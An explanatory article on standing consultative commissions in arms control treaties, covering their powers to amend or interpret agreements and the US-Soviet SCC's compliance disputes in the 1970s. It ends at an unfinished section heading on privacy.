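# Standing consultative bodies for updating arms agreements to new technology

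## Why arms agreements have standing bodies

A standing consultative body is a permanent commission that an arms treaty creates so that its parties can discuss compliance and agree on how to apply or adapt the rules. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their first, the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), in 1972 to oversee the two agreements from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for those missiles. Later treaties on missiles, bombers and observation flights had commissions of their own, and the organisation that carries out the ban on chemical weapons has a standing board of scientists.

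Such bodies exist because treaties tend to outlast the weapons they describe. The ABM Treaty, for example, had no end date. Everard's *Standing Consultative Commission on Arms Limitation* quotes Gloria Duffy, a scholar of arms control compliance, who took the creation of the SCC as a sign that both governments expected to adapt their agreements so that they could "endure despite technological change".

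### How a weapons treaty goes out of date

A treaty that limits weapons has to name them, but negotiators can only name what they know about, and designers keep developing new weapons. The Interim Agreement barred each side from converting launchers for "light" intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) into launchers for "heavy" ones, but it never stated how big a heavy missile was. According to a State Department report printed with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the American delegates wanted a figure and the Soviet delegates would not give one. On the last day of the talks, the Americans read out their own view that any missile with a volume significantly greater than the largest light missile then in service would count as heavy. The Soviet side did not accept this, and the undefined term led to a dispute when its next light missiles,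 including the SS-19, were considerably larger than the old ones.

New science causes a different problem, because it can produce a weapon that does the forbidden job without any of the parts a treaty lists. The ABM Treaty covered interceptor missiles, their launchers and radars, which made up a missile defence in 1972. Its drafters saw that a later defence might use something else, such as lasers, but they could not write detailed limits for machines that nobody had built. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that they therefore agreed to discuss limits on systems "based on other physical principles" if any appeared.

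Methods of checking compliance also become outdated. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) makes this point about the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty's procedures worked well for eliminating the missiles of the 1980s, but they were not designed to establish what a new missile could do.

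### Three tasks

People who praise or criticise these commissions often run together three quite different jobs.

One reason arms agreements have standing bodies is to clear up doubts about each side's conduct. If one side sees a structure in its satellite photographs that it cannot explain, it can ask the other side what the structure is. The answer may not satisfy the side that asked, but either way the rules stay the same.

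Standing bodies also adapt procedures. The SALT I agreements required the parties to dismantle or destroy launchers above the permitted numbers, but did not specify how to do this so that the other party could confirm the launchers were gone. The SCC made this its first priority and finished two protocols on it by June 1974. In 1976 it added rules for replacing missile defence equipment and moving a defence site, and found a way to speed up the urgent messages that the two governments had promised each other in a 1971 agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war.

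The remaining job is extending the rules to new technology, and the early record of this is thin. The SALT II treaty, which the two countries signed in June 1979 but never brought into force, would have given the SCC a clear case. An agreed statement (a text in which the parties settle how to interpret a provision without formally amending it) left the commission to work out criteria for deciding which future aircraft would count as heavy bombers. Before anyone had raised the matter with the Soviets, Sidney Graybeal, the first American commissioner, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in September 1979 that the task had already run into difficulty inside the US government.

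Graybeal's successor, Robert Buchheim, told the same hearing that the SCC spent the "overwhelming preponderance" of its time on implementation and only a small fraction on compliance. Six years later, *SCC* (1985), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noted that neither government had yet chosen to use the commission to negotiate or amend agreements, although its charter let it consider amendments. Its commissioners' good opinion of it in the 1970s therefore rested on procedures and on clearing up doubts, and is weak evidence that such a body can keep a treaty's definitions up to date.

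### No inspectorate and no judge

The American and Soviet governments checked each other's compliance themselves, whereas many multilateral treaties give that job to an independent organisation. They relied on "national technical means", which are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors. The ABM Treaty was the first to forbid a party to interfere with the other's national technical means, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*. The SALT I agreements also prohibited deliberate concealment that would defeat those means.

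Soviet secrecy was a large part of the reason arms agreements have standing bodies. Graybeal told the senators that Moscow treated secrecy as a national asset, to be given up only in exchange for something, and that American officials had learned this as early as a 1958 conference on surprise attack. The limits in the treaties were then shaped by what satellites could detect. Around 1966, he recalled, American planners turned from limiting missiles to limiting launchers, because launchers were easier to watch from above. This was sensible, but it made the rules depend on the sensors of the day as well as on the weapons.

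Inspections eventually began with the INF Treaty, but Podvig and Woolf explain that each state still analysed the evidence and reached its own verdict, and that no outside authority could rule on a dispute or enforce a ruling. To guard against cheating, negotiators aimed for treaties under which each side would detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond with its own forces.

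A commission between two governments can only be a place to talk. It has no third member and no casting vote, so either government can block any result by declining to agree. The Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) could not even declare which side was at fault.

### From Helsinki to Geneva

The SALT talks opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, as the Arms Control Association's *Fifty Years Ago, the First Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Began* recounts. Clark Clifford, Lyndon Johnson's last defence secretary, had already wanted a "continuing process of discussion" with Moscow about strategic issues, according to an official whom Everard cites. One side proposed permanent consultation in the opening session at Helsinki. The CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), a short official history, does not say which, but the State Department's 1979 report records that the Americans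 made the proposal and the Soviets agreed. Both sides then put a commission into their draft treaties, and Article XIII of the ABM Treaty, which they signed on 26 May 1972, provided for one.

Setting up the commission took another year. A joint working group of the two delegations began meeting in Geneva in November 1972, and by 18 December it had agreed on the founding memorandum but not the regulations. The U.S. SALT Delegation's *Standing Consultative Commission* (1972), a record of that morning's meeting, shows Graybeal and his Soviet counterpart arguing for forty minutes, largely about whether to label the document "Joint Draft Text". The Soviet side offered to accept the paragraph on privacy if the Americans dropped the label and met its other points on the document's form. Afterwards one of the Americans suggested, half joking, that they sign the memorandum and set the regulations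 aside. The two governments signed the memorandum on 21 December, but the commissioners did not sign the regulations until 30 May 1973, the day the first session opened.

In his *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon*, Melvin Laird urged the president to appoint the American members quickly. He wrote that the procedures for dismantling surplus test launchers needed attention and that questions about Soviet conduct might come up at any time. Those questions would need careful thought in advance, because challenging the Soviets could reveal how much American intelligence could detect.

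### How the commission worked

The U.S. and Soviet governments' very short *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* (1972) gave each side a commissioner, a deputy and whatever staff it thought necessary. It required at least two sessions a year, plus extra ones whenever either commissioner asked. In the 1970s the American commissioner was a civilian and his deputy came from the armed forces. The Soviet commissioner was a general, G. I. Ustinov, and his deputy was a diplomat, Viktor Karpov.

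The Standing Consultative Commission met in Geneva, generally alternating between the Soviet mission and an annex of the American one. Its first eight sessions lasted from just over two weeks to eleven weeks. The commission had held a little over two sessions a year since 1973 and had just closed its 55th by August 1997, when Disarmament Diplomacy's *ABM Treaty Demarcation Agreement* (1997) printed a statement from it. Under its regulations, the commissioners took turns as chair, told each other in advance, where possible, what they meant to raise, and could exchange messages between sessions. Working groups did much of the drafting.

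The delegates on both sides had little freedom. Buchheim told the senators that he and his colleagues on the commission did not choose which questions to raise. Officials from several agencies prepared the facts and options, and the president decided. By Everard's account, the Soviet delegates arrived with prepared statements and sent each American reply back to Moscow, so the commission was more a channel for messages than a negotiation.

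This could be slow. In April 1974, about two weeks into the third session, National Security Council officials Lodal and Sonnenfeld (1974) complained to Henry Kissinger in *SCC NSDM* that the Soviets were ready to discuss substance while the American representative still had no instructions. They called this "something of an embarrassment". The situation had improved only slightly by the autumn. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 272* (1974), which gave instructions for a session that began on 24 September, is dated 27 September.

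All of this happened in private. The SALT talks had also begun under a news blackout, which the Soviets proposed and the Americans accepted. The blackout dismayed the foreign correspondents in Helsinki, of whom Time's *Smiles and Suspicion at SALT* counted 220. The SCC's regulations likewise allowed the commission to publish its proceedings only if both commissioners expressly consented. Buchheim thought that privacy had made the exchanges unusually candid, though he admitted that it conflicted with the American preference for openness. Graybeal recalled that it was made clear during the drafting that the rule gave no commissioner a veto over a government that decided to publish, although this qualification is not in the text. In practice the press learned when a session opened and closed, and where the meetings were.

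### The later bodies

The SCC became the model for three more commissions between Washington and Moscow. The other two bodies in the table belong to treaties with many members.

| Body | Treaty, years in force | Members | What it could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) | ABM Treaty, 1972–2002; Interim Agreement, 1972–1977 | US and USSR; from 1993 US, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine | Dismantling and replacement procedures; shared readings of treaty terms |
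| Special Verification Commission (SVC) | INF Treaty, 1988–2019 | US and USSR; later US, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine | Compliance questions; measures to make the treaty work better |
| Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission (JCIC) | START, 1994–2009 | US, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine | As the SVC, plus some technical changes and how the treaty applied to new kinds of weapon |
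| Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) | New START, 2011–2026 | US, Russia | Much as the JCIC |
| Open Skies Consultative Commission (OSCC) | Treaty on Open Skies, since 2002 | All parties, 34 at most; the US left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 | Technical rules for observation flights and sensors, by consensus |
| Scientific Advisory Board (SAB) | Chemical Weapons Convention, since 1997 | 25 independent experts | Nothing; it advises the head of the chemical weapons organisation |

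Unlike the other bodies, the Chemical Weapons Convention's scientific board can leave decisions to others, because the convention also has an international inspectorate and governing bodies that can vote.

### What counts as success

New technology can produce a new type of weapon, which is a new model within a category the treaty already limits, such as another long-range ballistic missile. It can also produce a new kind of weapon, which fits none of the treaty's categories. The parties can respond with an agreed statement or with a technical change, which is a change to an annex, protocol or list that the treaty lets them adopt through a quick procedure. Otherwise they need an amendment, which each party must normally ratify, so a legislature can block it.

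A standing body can therefore be judged by whether the parties settled a problem that new technology had caused, who settled it, how fast, and whether they managed without a new treaty. Who settled it matters because a dispute that ends with a letter between two presidents is little evidence that the commission discussing it was effective. Speed matters because once a weapon is in service, the parties have to reverse its deployment, which is harder than preventing it.

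The SCC's 1974 dismantling procedures do well by most of these measures. The delegates finished them about thirteen months after the first session opened, and the foreign ministers signed them without reopening the treaty. But the procedures filled a gap in the paperwork and did not address new technology, so the episode is evidence only that a standing body can adapt procedures.

Politics makes it harder to judge how well a commission works. Podvig and Woolf reviewed three later disputes and concluded that the parties' commitment to arms control was the main factor in settling them. A quick settlement may therefore owe more to good relations than to a well-designed commission, and a failure may be one that no commission could have prevented. The fairest comparisons are between disputes that both governments wanted to settle, some of which were settled and some of which were not.

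## What the bodies may change without a new treaty

A commission's power to change a treaty depends largely on the verbs in its founding article. Article XIII of the ABM Treaty gave the SCC a wide range of subjects, but the SCC was only to "consider" most of them. These were doubts about compliance, unintended interference with national technical means, proposals for making the treaty more viable, proposals for further limits on strategic arms, and "possible changes in the strategic situation" that had a bearing on the treaty. The last of these is as close as the article comes to new technology. The list used "agree" only for the procedures and dates for dismantling missile defence equipment.

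Article XIV set a separate procedure for changing the treaty itself. Either government could propose an amendment, but it would take effect only by the procedure that had brought the treaty into force, which in the United States meant a two-thirds vote of the Senate. If the SCC discussed limits on lasers or other future defences, the governments could adopt them only as amendments under Article XIV. The two governments also had to review the treaty every five years, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's overview, *ABM Treaty*.

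The INF Treaty used stronger verbs. Its Article XIII required the parties to meet in the SVC if either requested it, to "resolve" compliance questions and "agree upon" measures to improve the treaty's "viability and effectiveness". The treaty's protocols on inspecting and eliminating missiles added that such measures would not count as amendments. START's Article XV gave the JCIC the same two powers and a third, which was to resolve how the treaty applied to a new kind of strategic weapon.

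Article XII of New START created the BCC and left the details to Part Six of the Protocol, the longer document attached to the treaty. Part Six gave the BCC the same three powers as the JCIC and let the parties use it to discuss how missile defence interceptors differ from long-range missiles, along with anything else either side raised. Article XV also let the parties use the commission to change the Protocol, provided the changes did not "affect substantive rights or obligations" (treaty text reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026).

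Article V, on modernisation, permitted new types of missile and bomber within the treaty's limits and gave each side the right to raise a new kind of weapon in the BCC. *New START ABA*, the American government's commentary, explains that the negotiators included this right "only for emphasis", since either side could already put any concern on the agenda. It adds that if one side deployed a new long-range non-nuclear weapon and the other disputed its claim that the treaty did not cover the weapon, the deploying side would have to try to resolve the matter in the BCC but would not have to delay deployment in the meantime.

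### From explanation to amendment

Governments can record the results of their talks in several forms, which differ in how binding they are and who must approve them.

| Instrument | Who must consent | Part played by legislatures | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Only the government that gives it | None | Not legally |
| Coordinated statement | Both governments, which settle the wording beforehand and each put it on record | None | Usually only politically |
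| Agreed statement | All parties | None if a commission adopts it later; a vote if it comes with the original treaty | Yes, as a reading of the existing text |
| Technical change | All parties, or under the CWC a procedure that can end in a vote | Normally none | Yes; it rewrites a protocol, annex or list |
| Amendment | All parties; under the CWC, no party may vote against | Ratification | Yes |

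One party's explanation cannot create a duty for another, though it can clear up a doubt. The day before signing New START, Russia issued a unilateral statement about American missile defences. The *New START US Senate Resolution of Ratification* (2010) declares that this statement imposed no legal obligation on the United States.

Coordinated statements suit points that both sides want on record but do not need in the treaty. At the last full meeting of the START negotiations, for example, the delegations exchanged formal statements about costs. They stated that, before any JCIC session on a party's territory, the parties would agree on who would pay for it, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, another American government commentary.

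Agreed statements matter more, because they can decide what a word in the treaty covers. New START came with ten of them, which the Senate approved with the treaty. A commission can also produce one years later, and then no legislature has to vote on it. The SCC did this in 1978, when it agreed on what it meant to test a missile "in an ABM mode". Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, explains in the Hudson Institute's *"New START" and Missile Defense* that under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of the parties' later agreements about its meaning. The United States has not ratified that convention, but many lawyers regard its rules on interpretation as binding custom.

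A commission can rewrite treaty text if the change is technical. The JCIC did this in October 1992, more than two years before START entered into force. It could act that early because the parties had agreed to apply the rules on the commission from the day they signed. The breakup of the Soviet Union had left a treaty between two countries with five parties, so the commission used its first agreement to add an annex to its own protocol. The State Department's *Annex 1 to the JCIC Protocol* includes a rule that the commission would record its agreements in five copies.

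The ABM Treaty's 1974 Protocol is an example of how long an amendment can take. It cut the permitted missile defence sites from two per country to one. Nixon and Brezhnev signed it in July 1974, but it did not enter into force until May 1976, even though both governments wanted the change and neither had to give up a site it was using.

### Where a technical change ends

The phrase "viability and effectiveness" is meant to let a commission change how the parties carry out their duties, but not the duties themselves. *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010), a fact sheet from the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, gives examples from START. The JCIC agreed on extra checks of the dimensions of submarine missiles' first stages, on notices about rescheduled activities, and on letting diplomats meet inspectors at the airport. None of these measures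 set new limits on weapons. However, the department published the fact sheet while the Senate was considering New START, so it had good reason to choose uncontroversial examples.

Changes to definitions are harder to classify. New START's 90 definitions were in Part One of the Protocol, which the commission could change. One of them limited the term "air-launched cruise missile" to types that a country had flight-tested from an aircraft or deployed on a bomber after 31 December 1986. The drafters chose that date to exclude the Tomahawk, a sea-launched missile that the United States had tested from an aircraft earlier. Moving the date back would have been a small edit to a technical document, but it would have changed which weapons the term covered.

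Whether a change was substantive therefore depended on its effect, wherever in the documents it appeared, and only the two governments could judge that. The Senate tried to settle some cases in advance. If Russia put long-range missiles on trains, the BCC could work out how the rest of the treaty applied to them. But if the resulting rights or obligations differed "significantly" from those for other mobile launchers, the United States would treat the agreement as an amendment. Any BCC limit on missile defences beyond the treaty's ban on converting launchers between offensive and defensive use would also need the Senate's consent, as would a ban on deploying long-range non-nuclear weapons.

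A U.S. Senate condition also required the president to consult the chairman and the senior minority member of the Foreign Relations Committee at least 15 days before any BCC meeting on a viability measure or a new kind of weapon. The consultation had to address whether the proposal amounted to an amendment. In its resolution on the 2002 Moscow Treaty, a much shorter agreement on warhead numbers, the Senate had written only that it "expects" briefings and consultations, according to the text published by the Arms Control Association. The 2010 condition was firmer, but it did not let the two senators veto a proposal.

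### The constitutional objection

American critics of New START thought these powers let a president bind the country without the Senate. Ford argued in a Hudson Institute essay that a change to the Protocol is as binding as an amendment, but the Senate does not vote on it. Ford also argued that the commission could in principle redefine its own authority, because Part Six, which lists its powers, is itself in the Protocol. Stephen Hadley, national security adviser to George W. Bush, called the power "troubling" and urged the Senate to prohibit its use. The Heritage Foundation's *Twelve Flaws of New START That Will Be Difficult to Fix* charged that the BCC's mandate was broad enough to allow new restrictions on missile defence.

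The point about self-definition is correct in theory, but in practice the rule on substantive rights still applied, and Ford himself judged from the history of similar bodies that paralysis was a greater danger than collusion. The requirement that both governments agree to every change does not answer the critics, because it protects each government from the other, whereas the senators were worried about their own president agreeing too readily. The confidentiality of the BCC's discussions made this problem worse, although its written agreements were public unless it decided otherwise.

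The dispute predates New START. In *When Is an Amendment Not an Amendment?*, Koplow (1992) predicted that changing arms agreements without the Senate would be the next big constitutional fight over foreign policy, and one broke out over the SCC's 1997 texts on missile defence. American law, at least, offers a middle way. The Justice Department's *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996) concluded that Congress could authorise the president to modify even an arms control treaty substantially by executive agreement. This requires an ordinary law, passed by simple majorities in both houses, instead of the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Congress would keep its say, but a minority of senators could no longer block a change.

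### The chemical convention's quick route

Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention set up the OPCW with a Conference of all member states, an Executive Council of 41 of them, and a technical staff under a Director-General. The Conference tries to decide matters of substance by consensus, but if that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority. It must also review the convention periodically in light of scientific and technological developments.

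Article XV sets out a slow route for amendments and a quick one for changes to the annexes. For an amendment to pass, a majority of all member states must vote for it at a special conference, with none against, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it. All changes to the Annex on Chemicals, which contains the Schedules, take the quick route. Purely administrative or technical changes to other annexes can also take it, except in a few protected parts, such as the rules for challenge inspections, which one member can demand in another at short notice.

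A member state starts the quick route by sending its proposal to the Director-General, who circulates it and has 60 days to evaluate its consequences. The Executive Council must send all members its recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. Members then have 90 days to object. If the Council has recommended adoption and nobody objects, the change is approved. If a member objects, the proposal goes to the next session of the Conference, which can put it to a vote. An approved change enters into force for every member 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval, unless the Council or the Conference sets a different period.

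An unopposed proposal can become binding in about a year, even on states that never replied to it. States first used this procedure to change the Schedules in 2019, when they added new nerve agents.

Adding a chemical to a Schedule creates new duties to declare it and to admit inspectors. Under New START, this would probably have counted as a change to substantive obligations and so required an amendment. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows such changes by naming the list that can change and the steps for changing it. Legislatures approved this arrangement when they ratified the convention, knowing which part of the text could change, so the constitutional objection is weaker here. If members disagree about whether some other annex change is technical, the Conference can decide.

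### Every party's veto

In a commission of two governments, either one can block any update. American delegates could therefore discuss missile defence in the BCC without risk of being outvoted, and no government could be bound by a limit on its weapons that it had not accepted. But the same rule lets a government block a sensible change for reasons unrelated to the change's merits.

START's rules were meant to make obstruction harder. A party had 14 days to answer a request for a JCIC session, and it had to attend even if the agenda had only one question. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission* traces the attendance requirement to Soviet reluctance to hold an SVC session solely about costs. For urgent compliance concerns, the reply was due in seven days, and the session could last no more than 30, so that neither side could stall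 by prolonging the talks. A delegation that attended could still refuse to agree.

The bodies also could do little if a government stayed away, as Russia did from the BCC in the treaty's last years. A boycott could block any measure that needed regular renewal in a commission. One such measure was the exchange of telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight. The two sides had to agree each year on how many launches to share data from, so the exchange stopped when Russia refused to meet. The limits on warheads and launchers did not need yearly agreement, and both governments said they were still observing them.

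The argument for looser rules is that, as technology changes, a veto favors whichever side is building something the treaty does not cover, because blocking an update leaves the old text in place. Two governments cannot use majority voting, but they could borrow other parts of the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure. They could treat silence after a deadline as consent, or specify in advance which lists their commission may change. They could also go further than New START by requiring a government to delay deploying a new weapon while the commission considers it.

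A state that expects to lose control over later changes may insist on a narrower treaty at the start or refuse to join. It could also leave, which under New START took three months' notice. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have less to fear from being outvoted because they have already given up chemical weapons altogether. For a member that complies, a new entry in the Schedules means some paperwork and perhaps some inspections, while a new entry in a missile treaty could force a state to give up a weapon it meant to keep.

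## Raising doubts in private: the SALT commission in the 1970s

The SCC finished its first product, a pair of dismantling protocols, in June 1974. The Interim Agreement let the Soviet Union have more than 740 missile launchers on submarines only if it retired an older launcher for each extra one, so the two governments had to agree on what "retired" meant. One protocol dealt with these offensive weapons and the other with missile defences.

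The Standing Consultative Commission (1974) attached the text on offensive weapons to the record of its closing meeting that June. The protocol required that satellites be able to detect any attempt to reactivate a dismantled launcher, and that reactivation take about as long as building a new one. To retire a silo, the owner removed the missiles and launch equipment, removed or destroyed the doors, door rails, exhaust ducts and launch tube, and left the hole open for six months before it could fill it with earth. The work had to begin by the day the replacement submarine started its sea trials and end within four months. Each side reported its progress twice a year at the commission's regular sessions, and the commission could amend the procedures itself.

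The last point to settle was where each side could break up old submarines. Moscow's wording arrived late on 18 June. The delegations met at 11 p.m. to accept it and again at 1.45 a.m. to initial the documents. They agreed to tell the press how long they had met but not at what time, in case the late hours caused speculation.

By early 1976 the Soviets should have dismantled 51 launchers, but 41 were late. American officials had decided to complain, but the Soviet delegation admitted the delay first. It promised to finish by 1 June and accepted an American demand that no more replacement submarines begin sea trials until then. According to the State Department, Moscow met both conditions. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that this was the only clear Soviet violation he knew of, and that it broke the commission's procedures, not the limits in the Interim Agreement. The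 two sides had little to argue about because they had a deadline and a list of parts to remove, whereas most of their other disputes were about vaguer wording.

### From a photograph to a reply

An American question usually began with satellite photographs or other intelligence that analysts could not explain. It went to an interagency group, called the Verification Panel until 1977, that prepared the president's options. Buchheim said officials chose what to raise ad hoc, apart from a few common-sense limits. A question had to relate to the terms of an agreement, and it should not expose intelligence sources, annoy everyone over something trivial or take more intelligence effort than the subject was worth. Graybeal compared the decision to chess, because officials had to think several moves ahead and check whether a complaint might be turned against American programmes.

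The commissioner then delivered an approved statement in Geneva. For the most delicate matters, only the commissioners, their deputies and their executive secretaries attended, often at the Soviet commissioner's suggestion. The replies convinced Graybeal that such questions reached the top of the Soviet leadership. Washington closed a question if a reply or new intelligence resolved its concerns. Otherwise the delegates raised it again at a later session, or the governments moved it to another forum.

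The two governments had exchanged notes about some doubts since 1973, but the SCC first took up compliance questions in January 1975, at a special session the Americans requested. In a secret briefing paper, *Meeting of the National Security Council*, Kissinger (1975) told President Ford that the Americans had raised four questions there. The Soviets brought complaints too. Buchheim said they always insisted on a roughly equal number of topics, and Graybeal thought some of their complaints, such as the one about disused Atlas and Titan missile sites, were partly meant to match the American ones.

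The table follows the State Department's report of July 1979, with the date of the first question about the silos from Everard.

| Raised by | Question | When | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Extra silos at Soviet missile fields | June 1973 | Closed in early 1977; the silos were launch-control posts |
| US | Growing concealment of weapons programmes | Early 1975 | US concluded in early 1975 that the growth had stopped |
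| US | Size of the SS-19 missile | Early 1975 | Moved to the SALT II talks |
| US | Air-defence radar apparently tracking ballistic missiles | Early 1975 | Activity stopped soon afterwards |
| US | Inaccurate Soviet notice about dismantling surplus missile defence test launchers | After July 1974 | US made clear that it expected accuracy in future |
| US | New missile defence radar on Kamchatka | After October 1975 | Soviets confirmed Kamchatka as a test range; the SCC clarified the rule on new ranges |
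| US | Late dismantling of 41 launchers | Early 1976 | Soviets admitted the delay and caught up |
| US | Net over a silo at a missile test range | After early 1977 | Soviets denied that the rule applied, but removed the net |
| USSR | Shelters over Minuteman missile silos | By January 1975 | US shrank them in 1977 and gave them up in May 1979 |
| USSR | 177 disused Atlas and Titan I launchers | Early 1975 | US supplied information; discussion ended in mid-1975 |
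| USSR | Radar on Shemya Island, Alaska | 1975 | US explained its purpose and believed the concern was over |
| USSR | Dismantling of a missile defence site at Malmstrom, Montana | After late 1974 | US showed before-and-after photographs |
| USSR | Press reports and official publications about the SCC | About 1975; again in March 1978 | US defended informing the public; Soviets did not formally raise it again |
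| USSR | New American early-warning radars | October 1978 | US gave technical details; Soviets took note |

### The silos without missiles

In 1973 American analysts noticed that some of the silos under construction at Soviet missile fields differed in design from the others. The Interim Agreement barred both sides from starting to build fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, so extra missile silos would clearly have violated it. The Soviets replied that the unusual silos were hardened launch-control posts, and that American satellites could confirm this.

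Most of the evidence supported the Soviet answer. Carl Duckett of the CIA said on 5 March that the agency had always believed the silos were control posts, according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1975). The Soviets had put in tunnels, underground buildings and extensive electronics, which General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought would be a very expensive way to disguise cheating. But the silos had quick-opening doors, and the Soviets had not destroyed the old control posts. William Colby, the CIA's director, said that if each conversion to a missile launcher took six months, and every group of silos had one of these posts, the Soviets might gain about 150 launchers.

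At the special session the Americans asked the Soviets to destroy the old posts and fit slower doors. The Soviet delegates only repeated that satellites could settle the question. In early 1977, after more talks and a review of its own intelligence, the United States accepted that the silos were control posts and closed the matter. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) objected that the government's public account did not explain what had happened to the old posts, a fair point since Washington had asked for their destruction. But even this paper found it implausible that Moscow would risk installing 150 illegal missiles.

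### Covers on both sides

The SALT I ban on deliberate concealment did not require either side to change its existing construction and maintenance practices. During 1974 the Soviets began hiding more. They put canvas and nets over equipment at two missile test sites, built sheds over the rail spurs at a missile factory and concealed sections of submarine hull. They also made dummy submarines, and when Colby showed the National Security Council a photograph of a bent rubber one, Kissinger said he did not know what it violated.

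When the Americans asked the Soviet delegates to stop the activities at four named places, the delegates replied that they could not find one of the activities and that the Interim Agreement did not cover test ranges. They could also have argued that nothing had changed, since Duckett had pointed out that some of the nets were older than the agreement. Kissinger told Ford that recent intelligence suggested the Soviets might already have cut back. The private complaint may have helped, but the timing alone does not prove it.

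The main Soviet complaint was very similar. Since 1962 American crews had worked on Minuteman silos under shelters of 300 or 700 square feet. In 1973, the year after the agreement, they began using prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet while they strengthened the silos. Between four and twelve were in place at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. The Americans said the shelters only kept out the weather, but a Soviet satellite could not see what was happening underneath. The new shelters were also hard to defend as existing practice because they were almost four times the size of the largest old ones. Graybeal thought this was the only legitimate complaint the Soviets had raised.

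In early 1977 both sides confirmed that neither should use shelters that impeded verification, and the United States cut the size of its own by almost half. The Soviets said the smaller shelters were still a hindrance, but the Americans refused to do more. The Americans gave way in May 1979, during the SALT II negotiations, when the Soviets complained that the shelters made it harder to tell Minuteman missiles with one warhead from those with several. The SALT II text then explicitly banned such shelters.

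Progress may have been slow partly because the Americans treated the shelters as something to trade. In 1975 they offered to modify the shelters as part of a deal that would clear up their doubts about Soviet conduct. Graybeal later told the senators that linking one compliance question to another was a mistake.

### How big is a heavy missile?

The SS-19 was a harder case because the facts were not really in dispute. It was clearly much bigger than the SS-11, the missile it was replacing, but the two sides had not agreed on a line between light and heavy missiles. The Americans had read out a definition at the end of the SALT I talks, but it did not bind Moscow because the Soviet delegation had refused it. Graybeal believed that the Soviets refused because they already knew how big their next missile would be. Even if they had accepted the definition, it would have been vague, because nobody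 had specified how much extra volume counted as "significantly greater". Kissinger advised Ford that the United States had little legal basis for claiming a violation.

James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, told the National Security Council that unilateral statements "make you feel good, but not much else". He thought that if this one restricted anyone, it restricted the United States, which had at least accepted its own words. The planned American MX missile would be about as big as the SS-19.

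The only figure both sides had accepted was for silos, whose dimensions they had agreed not to enlarge by more than 10 to 15 per cent. But, as Kissinger admitted at the same meeting, they never settled whether this limit applied to one dimension or to all of them. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume depends on its depth multiplied by the square of its diameter, and the choice greatly affects how much the volume could increase.

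| What grows by 15% | Volume is multiplied by | Increase in volume |
|---|---|---|
| Depth only | 1.15 | 15% |
| Diameter only | 1.15 × 1.15 = 1.32 | 32% |
| Depth and diameter | 1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 = 1.52 | 52% |

Paul Nitze, one of the American negotiators, said that the background to the talks ruled out increasing both the depth and the diameter of a silo by a full 15 per cent. SALT II would have removed the doubt by limiting the increase in a silo's volume to 32 per cent, regardless of how a side divided it between the two dimensions. Widening a silo by 15 per cent without deepening it would increase its volume by about the same amount.

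None of these readings would have stopped the SS-19. The Heritage Foundation put the SS-11's volume at 69 cubic metres and the SS-19's at about 100, some 45 per cent more. Duckett reported that the Soviets had deepened some silos by 15 per cent, which adds only 15 per cent to a silo's volume. Most of the extra room came from space that the SS-11 had left empty. Graybeal told the senators that the silo rule was meant to keep the SS-9, a far larger missile, out of SS-11 silos. It did that, and he thought no one should have expected it to solve the SS-19 problem too.

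The Soviets first tested the SS-19 in April 1973. *SALT Verification Panel Meeting* (Weiss, 1973) shows that officials were already discussing that September whether the new Soviet missiles would need modified silos. The Americans did not raise the missile in the SCC until early 1975. Raymond McCrory of the CIA explained that analysts had needed time to measure its volume precisely, and Graybeal added that officials had disagreed about how to approach the problem. The commission soon dropped the subject because the SALT II delegations were negotiating the same definition. Graybeal approved, since a government that negotiates one issue in two places is likely "to buy the same horse twice" by making concessions in both.

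The SALT II negotiators classified missiles as light or heavy by launch weight and payload weight instead of volume. They also made the SS-19, the missile that had started the argument, the largest that could count as light, so the new definition permitted it. Senator John Glenn was still uneasy. Only the Americans had given figures for the new limits, 90,000 kilograms for launch weight and 3,600 for payload. McCrory explained that these applied to America's own next light missile and that Washington had not presented them as the weights of the SS-19. The Soviets had said nothing, and Graybeal warned the senators not to take that as agreement.

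Buchheim assured the committee in writing that in every case the Soviets had stopped the practice in question or new information had allayed American concerns. The SS-19 was an exception, because the Soviets kept the missile and better information only confirmed that it was large. The commission could settle doubts about what the other side was doing, but the SS-19 required a new rule, which the two governments chose to write outside the commission.

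### The argument for privacy

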